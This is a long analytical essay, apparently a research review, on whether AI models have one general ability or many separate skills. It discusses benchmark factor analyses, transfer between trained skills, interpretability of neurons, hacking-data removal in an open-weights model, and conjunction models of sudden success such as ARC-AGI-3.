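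Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 19 reasoning tasks and found that controlling for the number of weights in each model reduced the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. An ordinary analysis produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variance. An analysis that took size into account produced two large factors instead, of 41% and 36%. But Kearns had also rescaled the scores to account for their limits of 0% and 100%. Rescaling alone gave factors of 41% and 37%, so accounting for size probably didn't cause the split.

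It isn't obvious that researchers should remove the effect of network size. On the generalist view, a bigger network should be better at most things, though it also has room for more separate skills.

Models also learn from much the same text, so they may have picked up the same facts and habits without having any general ability. Developers try to improve simultaneously on all the benchmarks their customers and rivals look at. Subtracting the time trend doesn't rule out such explanations. If two companies release models in the same month and one has ten times the budget, its model may be better at everything because the company paid for more work on each skill.

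### Thomson's many small elements

A general factor doesn't require a general ability, even in people. *g, a Statistical Myth* points out that whenever all the tests in a set correlate positively with one another, there must be a factor to which all of them contribute positively. In the essay's simulation of a thousand sets of random positive correlations between five imaginary tests, a single factor accounted for 47% of the variance on average, about as much as in human intelligence tests.

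In the 1910s, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson had already shown how independent causes could produce the positive correlations between test scores. He spent decades on the idea, and Tredoux (2025) reports that one of his examples involved 1,078,110 correlations, all calculated by hand.

Suppose a mind can contain 1,000 small elements, such as a fact about rivers or a habit of checking sums. Each person has only some of them, and having one doesn't make a person more likely to have another. Each test draws on a random 500 elements, and a person's score is how many of those 500 they have.

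1. Any two tests share about 250 elements, because each element in the first test has a 50% chance of being in the second.
2. The shared elements affect both scores. The other 250 in each test affect only one.
3. The correlation is the shared proportion, 250/500, or 0.5. In general, if each test draws on a share p of the elements, the expected correlation is p. If the shares differ, it is √(p₁p₂).
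4. With ten such tests, the first component takes (1 + 9 × 0.5)/10, or 55% of the variance.

A researcher who saw only the scores would find a stronger general factor than people usually have, even though this mind has no general ability. Hanson imagined von Neumann's mind similarly.

Tredoux thinks Thomson brought general ability back under another name, because an element that can help with any test that draws on it is itself a small piece of general ability. He also objects that the steps of a hard problem depend on one another, so something has to organise the elements, and a theory of intelligence should explain how. A network of agents raises a similar question about who does the orchestration.

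The first objection gets stronger as the correlations rise. To match the 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found, each test would have to draw on 73% of all the elements, and skills that overlap that much are hardly separate. Even so, it matters to an engineer whether the ability is made up of many elements. To raise every score by 50 marks in the mind with 1,000 elements, she would have to supply about 100 missing elements, since each one helps with only half the tests. With a single general ability, one improvement might be enough.

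Two newer theories also explain the correlations without a general ability. In *mutualism*, improving one skill helps improve others. A child who knows more words finds reading easier, and she learns more words by reading. In *process overlap theory*, tests share some widely used processes, such as those that control attention, but also need more specific ones. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes this theory as a new version of Thomson's model.

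On these accounts, the general factor results from how people do on the tests and doesn't cause their scores, just as a country's average income doesn't make anyone rich. But neither theory fully supports the piecemeal view. If AI skills helped one another grow, training one would improve others. If many tasks shared a weak process, that process could hold them all back until somebody improved it, much like a missing gear.

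### More factors and missing ones

Researchers don't agree on how many factors underlie AI models' test scores. The ADeLe Team, which develops a method for testing AI, notes that earlier studies found one, two or three. It attributes the disagreement to narrow sets of tests and a changing population of models. Developers may replace most of the leading models within a year, whereas the structure of human abilities stays much the same from one decade to the next.

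The team also points out that factor analysis can only detect abilities that differ between models. Nearly all current models can write a grammatical sentence, so grammar won't appear as a factor, even though a language model would be useless without it. An ability that every model lacks won't appear either. If no current model can learn properly on the job, for example, no analysis of their scores will find a factor for that ability, however much it would improve their other skills. The general factor is therefore almost no evidence about whether AI lacks an ability of this kind.

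The ADeLe Team prefers to choose the abilities in advance. Its list has 18, including attention, reasoning and several kinds of knowledge, and the team rates each question's demands, as Prunty and colleagues did. It used the resulting profiles of 15 models to predict which questions each model would answer correctly on unfamiliar kinds of task. Given one question that a model had got right and one that it had got wrong, the predictions rated the first as more likely to be answered correctly about 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. So the list is useful for forecasting, but that doesn't mean a model has 18 separate mechanisms. *Beyond Scores* (2026) uses 35 abilities to describe performance in maths alone.

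People can consistently believe both that models have only one to three underlying abilities and that their skills are jagged, although the team also argues that they can't. A general factor describes how models differ from one another, while jaggedness describes how they differ from people. If every model were very good at chemistry and very bad at tying knots, and the better models were slightly better at both, their scores would show a perfect general factor even though their skills were very uneven.

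This seems to be roughly what happens. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found a general factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks. They then gave ten recent models some tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that can't contain one. People scored about 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see their earlier moves, so they had trouble remembering. GPT-5 could always see its earlier moves, but in one version it scored only 0.63 from pictures alone. It scored 0.99 when the researchers added a text description with no new information about the game, so its trouble was in using the information in the pictures.

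A single factor fits the results of safety tests even worse. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety tests. One factor accounted for 47% of the variance but fitted the data badly. The best analysis used three factors, which together accounted for 77%. Some correlations between tests were strongly negative. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on a test of whether they would answer harmless requests that looked suspicious. Refusing depends more on caution than on skill, so this is only weak evidence against a general ability, but it does show that AI scores don't have to rise together.

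### Deep and contingent worlds

The Claudiness essay describes two worlds that could have produced the benchmark scores. In the *deep* world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated, and developers can improve the model only by improving that ability. In the *contingent* world, the abilities are separate, and improving each one takes completely different work. Developers do all of that work because their customers want models that can do many things.

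Suppose a company's old model scores 40% in maths, law and coding, and its new one scores 80% in all three. In the deep world, the company improved a single ability, while in the contingent world it hired a team for each subject. The scores and the general factor are the same in both worlds. They would differ only if the company dismissed its law team, because the next model would still get better at law in the deep world but not in the contingent one.

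In AI, skill at one task has sometimes come with skill at others, but not always. AlphaGo's skill at Go did not help it with other tasks, while early language models beat specialised programs at many tasks.

Epoch AI counts Claudiness as a little evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't also become exceptional at advanced maths. The errors in Ho and colleagues' predictions fit this. Claude models did better than expected on a coding benchmark and worse than expected on one that involved images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse. In a purely deep world, a company's priorities shouldn't matter so much. But these differences are small compared with the general factor, so there could still be a lot of shared ability.

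Developers' spending on training environments for particular industries may be stronger evidence, though such training might also build a general ability. Epoch AI suggests finding a test of something really unusual and checking whether scores on it correlate with the general factor. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. Researchers also tend to pay more attention to new tests when the best models fail them. Training a model on one skill and measuring the others would be a more direct test.

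AI could keep improving at almost everything in either world, but in the contingent one, developers would have to pay for every gain on every benchmark. If they stopped funding work on a skill, it would stop improving, even if the models were still getting better at coding.

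## Whether skills share the same machinery

Researchers can test whether skills share the same machinery by training a model on one skill and testing it on others. They can also leave out the training material for one skill and see whether the model learns it anyway, or look inside the network to see whether different tasks use the same parts.

### Training one skill and testing others

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, gave a model with 7 billion weights extra training only on constraint puzzles, the kind in which Anna can't sit next to Ben and Carla must have a window seat. The model first imitated worked solutions and then went through reinforcement learning. After this training, the share of very hard competition maths problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%.

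To find out why, they sorted the steps in the model's written reasoning into nine kinds. Imitating puzzle solutions taught the model a repertoire of steps, which raised its maths score by 7 percentage points. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to combine those steps into longer chains of working and checking, which added another 6 points. So the model seems to have learned a way of working that suits both puzzles and maths. Similarly, someone who gets used to checking every row of a sudoku may make fewer slips in algebra without having learned any algebra.

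Transfer between neighbouring parts of maths is less surprising, but here too the training method matters. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples to false theorems, such as the number 2 for the claim that all primes are odd. A program checked each answer. On primary-school word problems, the model scored 83% before this training, 82% after imitating correct examples, and 88% after reinforcement learning. On harder problems, reinforcement learning raised its score from 13% to 65%, though some of that gain probably came from learning to present answers in the expected form.

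Training on one subject can also weaken a model's other abilities. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning. Most of those that did well in maths had not improved much elsewhere. Huan and colleagues then trained a single model on maths alone, using different methods. The gains from reinforcement learning carried over well to other subjects, but imitation often damaged abilities the model already had.

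How much training on one skill improves others also depends on what the model already knows. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) compares six domains. Models improved at maths, code and science even when the reinforcement learning was in other domains, but they improved little at logic, simulation and data tables unless they trained on them directly. Pretraining covers maths, code and science much more thoroughly, so training in other domains may have brought out knowledge the models already had. Within maths and code, scores rose most readily on the easier tests.

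Transfer between skills can be hard to interpret. *REASONING GYM* (2025) trained a model with 3 billion weights on one category of task at a time and tested it on categories it hadn't trained on. Training on games improved algebra by 21.8% and a group of tasks labelled cognition by 13.1%, although the model remained poor at the games. The paper suggests that the model learned to satisfy constraints, which is useful in algebra too. But the model barely learned the games, so skill at them can't explain much of the improvement. It may just have learned to work more carefully or to finish its answers.

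Shao and colleagues (2025) showed in *Spurious Rewards* how large such effects can be. They rewarded a maths model at random, and its score on a set of competition problems still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so most of the gain must have come from ability the model already had. Random rewards worked on Qwen models, which *Reasoning Gym* also used, but often failed on other families. The puzzle experiment used a model from another family, so its result is somewhat more reliable.

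Developers can also make transfer more likely. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) proposes a standard way of calling tools and a fixed prompt format, so that agents that learn to use a code interpreter from maths problems alone will also use it in other subjects. If such measures are necessary, a model may have an ability but fail to use it because the new task looks different.

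People aren't much better at transferring what they learn. Kilov describes an experiment in which students learned to solve a problem about planting a garden, then were given the same problem reworded to be about arranging a marching band. Even when the experimenters told them which numbers corresponded, only 50% to 68% succeeded. In another study, graduates who had taken economics courses did no better on everyday economic questions than those who hadn't. As with Kilov's surgeons, uneven transfer doesn't rule out general intelligence.

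These results are hard to reconcile with an extreme contingent world, in which training on one skill never helps another. But if all skills depended on a single ability, logic and data tables should have benefited as much as science did. A mixture seems more likely, in which skills share some habits of reasoning but also require a lot of separate knowledge. Most of the tests were short written problems with definite answers, so they are weak evidence about whether training on puzzles and algebra would help with a task like running a shop.

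### General models against specialists

Protein design is a good field for comparing general and specialised models, because biologists had already built excellent specialised programs for it, such as RFdiffusion, which generates three-dimensional protein shapes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, describes how the company's general models now design proteins using reasoning and code. To design a small protein that would stick to part of an immune receptor, for example, the model first proposed how the two might fit together, then wrote and ran programs to explore suitable shapes.

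In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the protein shapes, while specialised models chose the amino acids (the chemical units that make up a protein) and helped choose which designs to test. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) reports that 35 of the 322 tested designs (10.9%) bound to their targets. The original RFdiffusion paper reported 19%. RFdiffusion also leaves the amino acids to another program, so the help GPT-6.2 received doesn't make the comparison unfair, but the two figures come from separate experiments.

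GPT-6 did better when it redesigned the amino-acid sequences of existing proteins, which is easier because those proteins already worked. Of 182 new versions of the binding loops in six small antibodies, 70% bound to an intended target. Of 272 altered pieces of five medical antibodies, 66% could still bind.

The general models are also improving quickly. On MotifBench, a computer test of designing proteins around a required piece of structure, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. A newer internal model produced acceptable designs 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion.

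A general model can beat a specialist whether or not its skills share machinery, so whether this supports the generalist view depends on how the newer model improved. If it got better at protein design because it got better at geometry and programming, then protein design shares a lot with other skills. If OpenAI trained it on large amounts of protein data, it may have gained one more separate skill.

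Anthropic took a different approach a few months earlier. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, reports that Claude produced working binders for 14 of 15 targets, with hit rates of roughly 22% to 35%. But Claude did this by running RFdiffusion's successor and many other specialised programs, with a prompt of about 30,000 tokens explaining which tools to use, when, and which scores to trust. The work took 12,500 hours on powerful AI chips.

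Horsman thinks the advance was in orchestration, and that Claude hadn't suddenly learned the physics of proteins. This is close to the division of labour that Drexler described. But Claude could follow a long manual on a subject outside its usual work, which takes more generality than Drexler expected a coordinator to need.

Both views predict that concentrating on one job helps, so a specialist's success is weaker evidence than it looks. Kilov compares specialised skill to a corkscrew, which opens wine better than a pocketknife but is useless for almost everything else. Even a person with great general intelligence would rather have the corkscrew to open a bottle. Epoch AI noted that some specialised models remained prominent among AI products, including Cursor's Tab, which completes code as a programmer types. A small model that answers instantly may suit that job better than a larger,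 more capable one.

### Leaving out the hacking material

In October 2026, the Chinese laboratory Moonshot tried to limit one skill in a model by removing the training specific to it. Moonshot was about to release Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights anyone would be able to download, and it didn't want to hand out a better hacking tool. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. Moonshot traced this to security material in the later training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

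Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux operating system. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run arbitrary code. A version trained with the security material succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, compared with 81% for the released version, which was trained without it, and 33% for the previous model, Kimi K3 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

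The score rose by 57.5 points with the security material and by 48 points without it, so about five-sixths of the improvement remained. This comparison makes the released model look slightly better than it should, because a score already near 100% has little room to rise. Without the material, the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%. Odds have no such ceiling. K3's odds of success were about 0.5 to 1, and they doubled roughly 4.3 times with the material and 3.1 times without it, so by this measure nearly three-quarters of the improvement remained.

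The obvious explanation is that hacking consists largely of other skills. To exploit a flaw, a programmer has to read unfamiliar code, guess what it will do with a strange input, try it and work out why it failed, much as she does when fixing an ordinary bug. Moonshot also used far more reinforcement learning for K3.1 Pro than for K3, across hundreds of kinds of task, and persistence on long tasks would help with most of them.

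The improvement has other possible explanations. Maier infers that both models have the same pretrained base. If so, K3.1 Pro still had whatever the base learned about hacking. K3 had that knowledge too and scored only 33%, so it can't explain the improvement alone. But later training may have taught the new model to use it, as training on puzzles apparently brought out knowledge of maths. Moonshot's filter may also have missed some relevant text. For example, a discussion of why a program crashes when somebody types a very long name teaches a lot about security, even if nobody in it mentions hacking.

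The test may also have required less security knowledge than real hacking does. An attacker usually has to find the flaw first, but here the model knew that a flaw existed and had a hint. Removing the material might have lowered the model's score more on a test of finding unknown flaws in closed-source software.

The 9.5-point drop is some evidence for the piecemeal view, because the security material would have made no difference if only coding ability mattered. General training accounted for most of the model's performance, and particular knowledge, perhaps of specific tricks for getting past a program's defences, improved it further.

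Kilov describes a human case that points the other way. Garry Kasparov beat an opponent 4–0 at chess in 1998, but a month later he only drew 3–3 with the same man when both could use a computer. The computers did the tactical calculation for both players, which removed Kasparov's advantage in it and most of his lead. One short match is weak evidence, but it suggests that a single narrow skill can account for most of the gap between two experts.

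Another way to remove a skill is to train a finished model to forget it, which researchers call *unlearning*. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that had gone through unlearning on cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the dangerous knowledge without removing it. A low score on a skill after unlearning is therefore poor evidence that the skill was separate enough to remove. Moonshot's method doesn't have this problem in the same form, because the model never learned the skill.

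### Many separate skills and one smooth curve

As developers make language models bigger and train them on more data, the models' errors in predicting text fall along a smooth curve. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud et al., 2023) shows how a large number of separate skills could produce this curve, even though it looks like a single ability slowly getting stronger.

They suppose that predicting text involves many small skills, which they call *quanta*, and that a model either has a given skill or doesn't. Some skills are useful all the time, such as putting a full stop at the end of a sentence. Others are rarely useful, such as continuing a list of Danish kings. A model learns the most useful ones first. If we number the skills in that order, the share of cases that need skill k is

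p(k) = k^−(1+α)/Z

where α controls how quickly the skills become rarer, and Z is a constant that makes the shares add up to 1. A model that has learned the first n skills still makes errors on cases that need any of the others. Adding up the shares of those remaining skills gives an error of approximately

E(n) ≈ E∞ + c × n^−α

where E∞ is the error that no model can avoid, and c is a constant. This is a *power law*, the same kind of curve that real models follow.

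If α = 1, and a model always succeeds with the skill it needs and always fails without it, then the first skill covers 61% of cases, the second 15% and the third 7%.

| Skills learned | Cases the model still gets wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 10 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% |

From ten skills onwards, every tenfold increase in the number of skills cuts the errors to about a tenth. The model learns each skill all at once, but by the hundredth, each skill affects only about one case in 16,000, too few to produce a noticeable step in the total error. Real language models improve much more slowly with size. Their α is around 0.08, so ten times as many skills would remove only about 17% of the avoidable error.

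Michaud and colleagues tested this on a small network trained on hundreds of simple puzzles, some of which came up much more often than others. The network learned individual puzzles suddenly, but its average error fell smoothly. They also looked for quanta in language models by grouping predictions that changed a model's weights in similar ways during training. In one group, the model was continuing a numbered sequence, and in another it was starting a new line in fixed-width text. As models got bigger, their predictions improved sharply for some pieces of text and gradually for others, perhaps because the latter needed several skills.

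This is the most exact version of the piecemeal view, and it explains how progress can be steady even if learning isn't. But a smooth curve can't confirm it, because other theories also predict power laws. In one, a bigger network approximates a complicated function in finer detail, without learning separate skills.

The basic version also leaves out transfer by assuming that learning one skill doesn't help with cases that need another. The puzzle experiment suggests that this assumption is too simple. The theory also allows skills to be broad. Copying a pattern from earlier in a text could be a single quantum, yet it helps with poems, computer code and legal contracts. The most useful skills would come first in the order because many kinds of text need them.

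An integration threshold is still possible, because the shrinking contribution of each new skill applies only to errors in predicting text. Some skills are rare in writing but very valuable in an agent. People seldom write down the moment when they realise that their whole plan is wrong, for instance, so a model might learn to recognise it very late. A skill that an agent needs before its other skills work together could be learned long after most of them.

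### Narrow rules and shared concepts

Looking inside a network can show whether it solves a task with one method or many. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) traced how several open language models answered simple sums. It found that the models used a "bag of heuristics", a large set of narrow rules that each push towards certain answers, rather than the method children learn at school or a memorised table of answers.

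Suppose the sum is 47 + 38. One neuron might respond whenever the answer is between 80 and 89 and make all of those answers more likely. Another might do the same for answers ending in 5. Neither neuron computes the sum, but 85 is the only answer that both make more likely. In a real model, many more rules contribute, and some of them are wrong for any given sum. These rules accounted for most of the models' accuracy from early in training.

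This is excellent evidence for separate parts within arithmetic, but other tasks may also use those parts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, by looking at *features*, patterns of activity that each represent something such as a place or a grammatical role. One feature that took part in adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 was also active when the model worked out the year of a journal volume from the year the journal began. A very narrow rule for addition was therefore useful in writing a reference, a task that doesn't look like arithmetic.

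Other features worked across languages. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, it used many of the same features in all three languages to represent smallness and the idea of an opposite. Separate features then put the answer into the right language. Claude 3.5 Haiku also shared more than twice as large a proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. A model that learns a fact in English could then use it in French without separate training.

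They also tested whether the model could reuse a step with different contents. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then answered Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered Sacramento. So the model had a way of getting from a state to its capital that worked on whichever state it was given, rather than just a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. Newer work has found similar steps in small sets of individual neurons.

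A model can contain thousands of narrow parts and still use the same ones for many tasks. The piecemeal view is right that the parts in these examples are narrow, but how much learning transfers between tasks depends on how often they share parts.

### Single-purpose neurons

Two groups recently revised the common belief that networks cram unrelated concepts into the same neuron to save space, so that one neuron might respond to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, Cammarata argued that this is mostly wrong. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts the two directions separately. By that count, roughly 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, and another 7% or so have two related jobs.

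The estimate depends on what counts as one job. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic but also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata treats these as offshoots of a single concept. Another neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then learned to detect "diy", and eventually detected "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron after training might have thought its jobs were unrelated.

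In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic the following month, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output, not only at what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Their measure differs from Cammarata's, but both results suggest that neurons mix concepts less than people had thought.

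This doesn't prove that skills are separate too, because a neuron usually recognises or contributes one concept, and a concept isn't a skill. Knowing about the Titanic is useful for a history essay, a film quiz and a physics question about why ships float, so the Titanic neuron could help with all three.

Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in one of Meta's Llama models that makes the name "John" more likely both when the question is about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel, two otherwise unrelated subjects.

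Most skills also need many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change a lot of them to make a model get even a single fact wrong. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how many neurons a model needs for each token, or piece of a word. They kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the selected parts of each layer and switched off the others, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Although 320 is a small fraction of those neurons, it is still a large number per layer for a single token.

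Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons, each with a single function, and that arithmetic and chemistry each use 80 of them. In one model the two subjects share 60 neurons, and in another they share none. Improving the neurons used for arithmetic would probably help with chemistry in the first model but not in the second. Cammarata's estimate of the share of single-purpose neurons would be 100% for both models. To find out whether skills are separate, researchers need to measure how much the sets of neurons overlap, which they can't do by counting single-purpose neurons.

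It is also unclear whether bigger models share more machinery between skills. Cammarata trained versions of an image-recognition network across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small ones, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while in the large ones different neurons responded to different kinds. But bigger language models seem to share more between languages. These findings can both be true if a bigger model has finer concepts but uses each one in more places, as an expert botanist has separate concepts for forty kinds of oak and can use them in any language she speaks.

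In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. Bigger models therefore use a smaller share of the network at a time, as we might expect if its parts are specialised, but they combine more neurons in each prediction.

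Skills can overlap even when a developer trains them separately. In their second article, Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of models before and after *finetuning*, the extra training that gives a finished model a new behaviour. The new behaviours reused what neurons had learned to do in pretraining. A developer may therefore still have to train a skill but find that the model already has most of its parts, so the next skill would cost less to train than the piecemeal view suggests.

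## How gradual gains can produce sudden success

Most useful jobs require several skills at once, whether or not those skills share any neurons. An agent that finds the cheapest flight but misspells the passenger's name has not made a usable booking. An AI's success rate can therefore stay low while its skills improve, then rise quickly, so a jump in what AI can do is poor evidence that its abilities have joined together.

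### Ten steps in a row

Suppose a task has ten steps, an agent gets each one right with probability p, and a single failure ruins the task. The agent's chance of finishing is p^10.

| Reliability at each step | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a task has ten independent steps that must all succeed, raising the success rate at each step from 80% to 81% adds about 1.4 percentage points to the chance of finishing, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds nearly 9.

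How sudden the success looks depends on how fast reliability improves. For a task with many steps, the chance of finishing is about e^(−nε), where n is the number of steps and ε is the error rate at each one. Doubling the steps has the same effect as doubling the error rate, so a task twice as long reaches nearly the same chance of success one halving of the error rate later. This is one way to get steady growth in the length of tasks that agents can finish. Raising the chance of finishing a task from 1% to 90% takes about five and a half halvings, which is about five and a half years if errors halve every year but less than eight months if they halve every six weeks.

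### A hundred separate skills

A second model has 100 skills, each of which a system either has or lacks, and every task needs ten of them chosen at random. A system with s skills can do a share C(s,10)/C(100,10) of the tasks, where C(s,10) is the number of ways to choose ten skills from s. The last column shows this share if a person can cover one missing skill per task.

| Skills acquired | Tasks it can do alone | Tasks it can do with one skill covered |
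|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.06% | 0.8% |
| 80 | 9.5% | 36% |
| 90 | 33% | 74% |
| 95 | 58% | 92% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% |

If developers add ten skills a year, the system can do fewer than a tenth of the tasks without help after eight years, and all of them after ten. No skill in this model affects any other. Yet the hundredth skill raises the share of tasks the system can do by ten percentage points, because it was the only skill still missing for a tenth of all tasks. Anyone who saw only the tasks might think this skill was special, although any of the other 99 would have had the same effect if it had come last.

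Shah's example of a shared factor that rises by five points a year produces a similar curve. So gradual gains in either one general ability or a hundred unrelated ones can lead to years of apparent failure followed by rapid success.

### When the assumptions fail

Both models assume independence and no workarounds, but real work often breaks these assumptions. For instance, failures may cluster. If an agent is perfect on half of its tasks and 80% reliable at each step on the other half, its average reliability per step is 90%, but it finishes 55% of ten-step tasks, compared with 35% if it were 90% reliable at each step of every task. In the extreme case, where the agent gets either every step of a task right or every step wrong, its success rate rises linearly with its average reliability.

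Workarounds also make the final rise in success less steep. If a person can cover one missing skill in each task, the last five skills add 8 percentage points instead of 42. The order of learning matters too. Suppose each task needs nine of fifty common skills and one of fifty rare ones. A system that has learned only the common skills can't complete any task, but each rare skill it then learns adds 2 percentage points.

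Error checking is more awkward for the piecemeal view. An agent that is 80% reliable at each step completes each step 96% of the time if it notices every failure and can retry once. It then finishes 66% of ten-step tasks, compared with 11% without retries. Noticing mistakes is only one skill, but it raises the success rate on every long task at once, so someone who expects a threshold could fairly call it a missing piece.

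A sudden jump in success is therefore most likely in jobs with many steps, where mistakes are hard to undo and nobody is there to help. An agent working alone on a project for a month fits this description much better than a translation program does.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have debated such jumps in language models. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities" in large models that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from smaller ones. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that these abilities were artefacts of how researchers scored the tests. Morris and colleagues mention both papers when they argue that jaggedness is built into current models.

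The reply applies the ten-step model to exams. Suppose a model has to work out a six-digit number and gets credit only if every digit is right. As its accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 80% and then 95%, its score rises from 2% to 26% and then 74%. A marker who gave credit for each digit would have seen the model improving before it got many whole answers right.

That is a good reason to give partial credit when forecasting, but the jump is still real for someone using the model. A payment won't reach the right account if one of the six digits in the account number is wrong. Scoring without partial credit also can't explain every case, since some of the sharp improvements that Michaud and colleagues found were in prediction error, which reflects small gains.

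A test can also hide early progress by being too hard. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) presents a set of visual puzzles on which scores below 5% are probably noise. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on it, after 53% on the earlier ARC-AGI-1. People need about five minutes for a newer puzzle and thirty seconds for an older one. If a new puzzle were ten old ones in a row, o3 should have solved 0.53^10 of them, or about 0.2%. The test couldn't distinguish 0.2% from 3%, so a model could have become several times better without anyone being able to tell. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry in the annual ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 91.25% in 2026, up from 24.03% the year before.

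### From 0.5% to 70% on ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI-3 test is a more recent case of a sudden rise. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report by the foundation that runs the test, breaks agency into exploring, working out the rules, identifying the goal, and planning how to reach it. The test is close to a conjunction model by design, because a player needs all four skills and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

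On the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, the best model in March 2026 was Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced the next notable score, 1.5%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. Faisal reports that by December Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 81.2%, passing GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%.

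The scoring accounts for some of the steepness. A level's score is (h/a)², where h is the number of moves a typical successful person needed and a is the number the AI needed, so an AI that takes twice as many moves gets 25%. Later levels count for more, and a player can't skip any. In a five-level game, a model that has a 20% chance of getting past each level and uses twice as many moves as people has an expected score of 0.5%. With a 90% chance and as many moves as people, the expected score is 69%. Those happen to be close to the scores in March and November. The improvement between them would still be very large, but it wouldn't require a new kind of ability. The scoring is harsh on people too, since OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

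ARC Prize also changed the test conditions slightly around the time of the Opus 4.8 result, rewording the standard prompt to invite models to carry notes from turn to turn.

A defender of the piecemeal view can add that scores were already climbing before September. Measured by odds, as with Moonshot's hacking test, performance doubled about four times between March and July, and about four more times by early September. The pace of improvement roughly doubled, which is a much less dramatic change than the rise from 8% to 63% suggests. Some leading models also score in the middle of the range, with Gemini 4 Argon at 49.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.16%, according to the software maker Strands Agents for the latter. If models crossed a single sharp threshold, we would expect fewer scores in between.

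People who expect a threshold can point to how the games were chosen and kept private. The designers rejected a new game if a single program that solved both it and an older game could be less than half as long as two separate programs. They also kept the scored games private. Getting better at 55 such games together looks more like one improved ability than 55 new skills. But developers could have trained on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Gemini 3, while solving a puzzle from an earlier test in the series, used the series' number code for colours without having been told it.

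Mathematics also supports the threshold view. According to Faisal, the organisers think AI's recent proofs on the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis rely on the same abilities as the games, including planning, memory and exploration. But mathematics and the games both have fixed rules and definite answers. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what a user wants. It also failed to sell anything in Andon Labs' test with real businesses. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) called the first Astra a genuine advance but expected many problems on open-ended tasks. The rise is therefore good evidence of a shared ability to learn rule-bound worlds, but much weaker evidence that AI's abilities in general have combined.

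### The same model with a better memory

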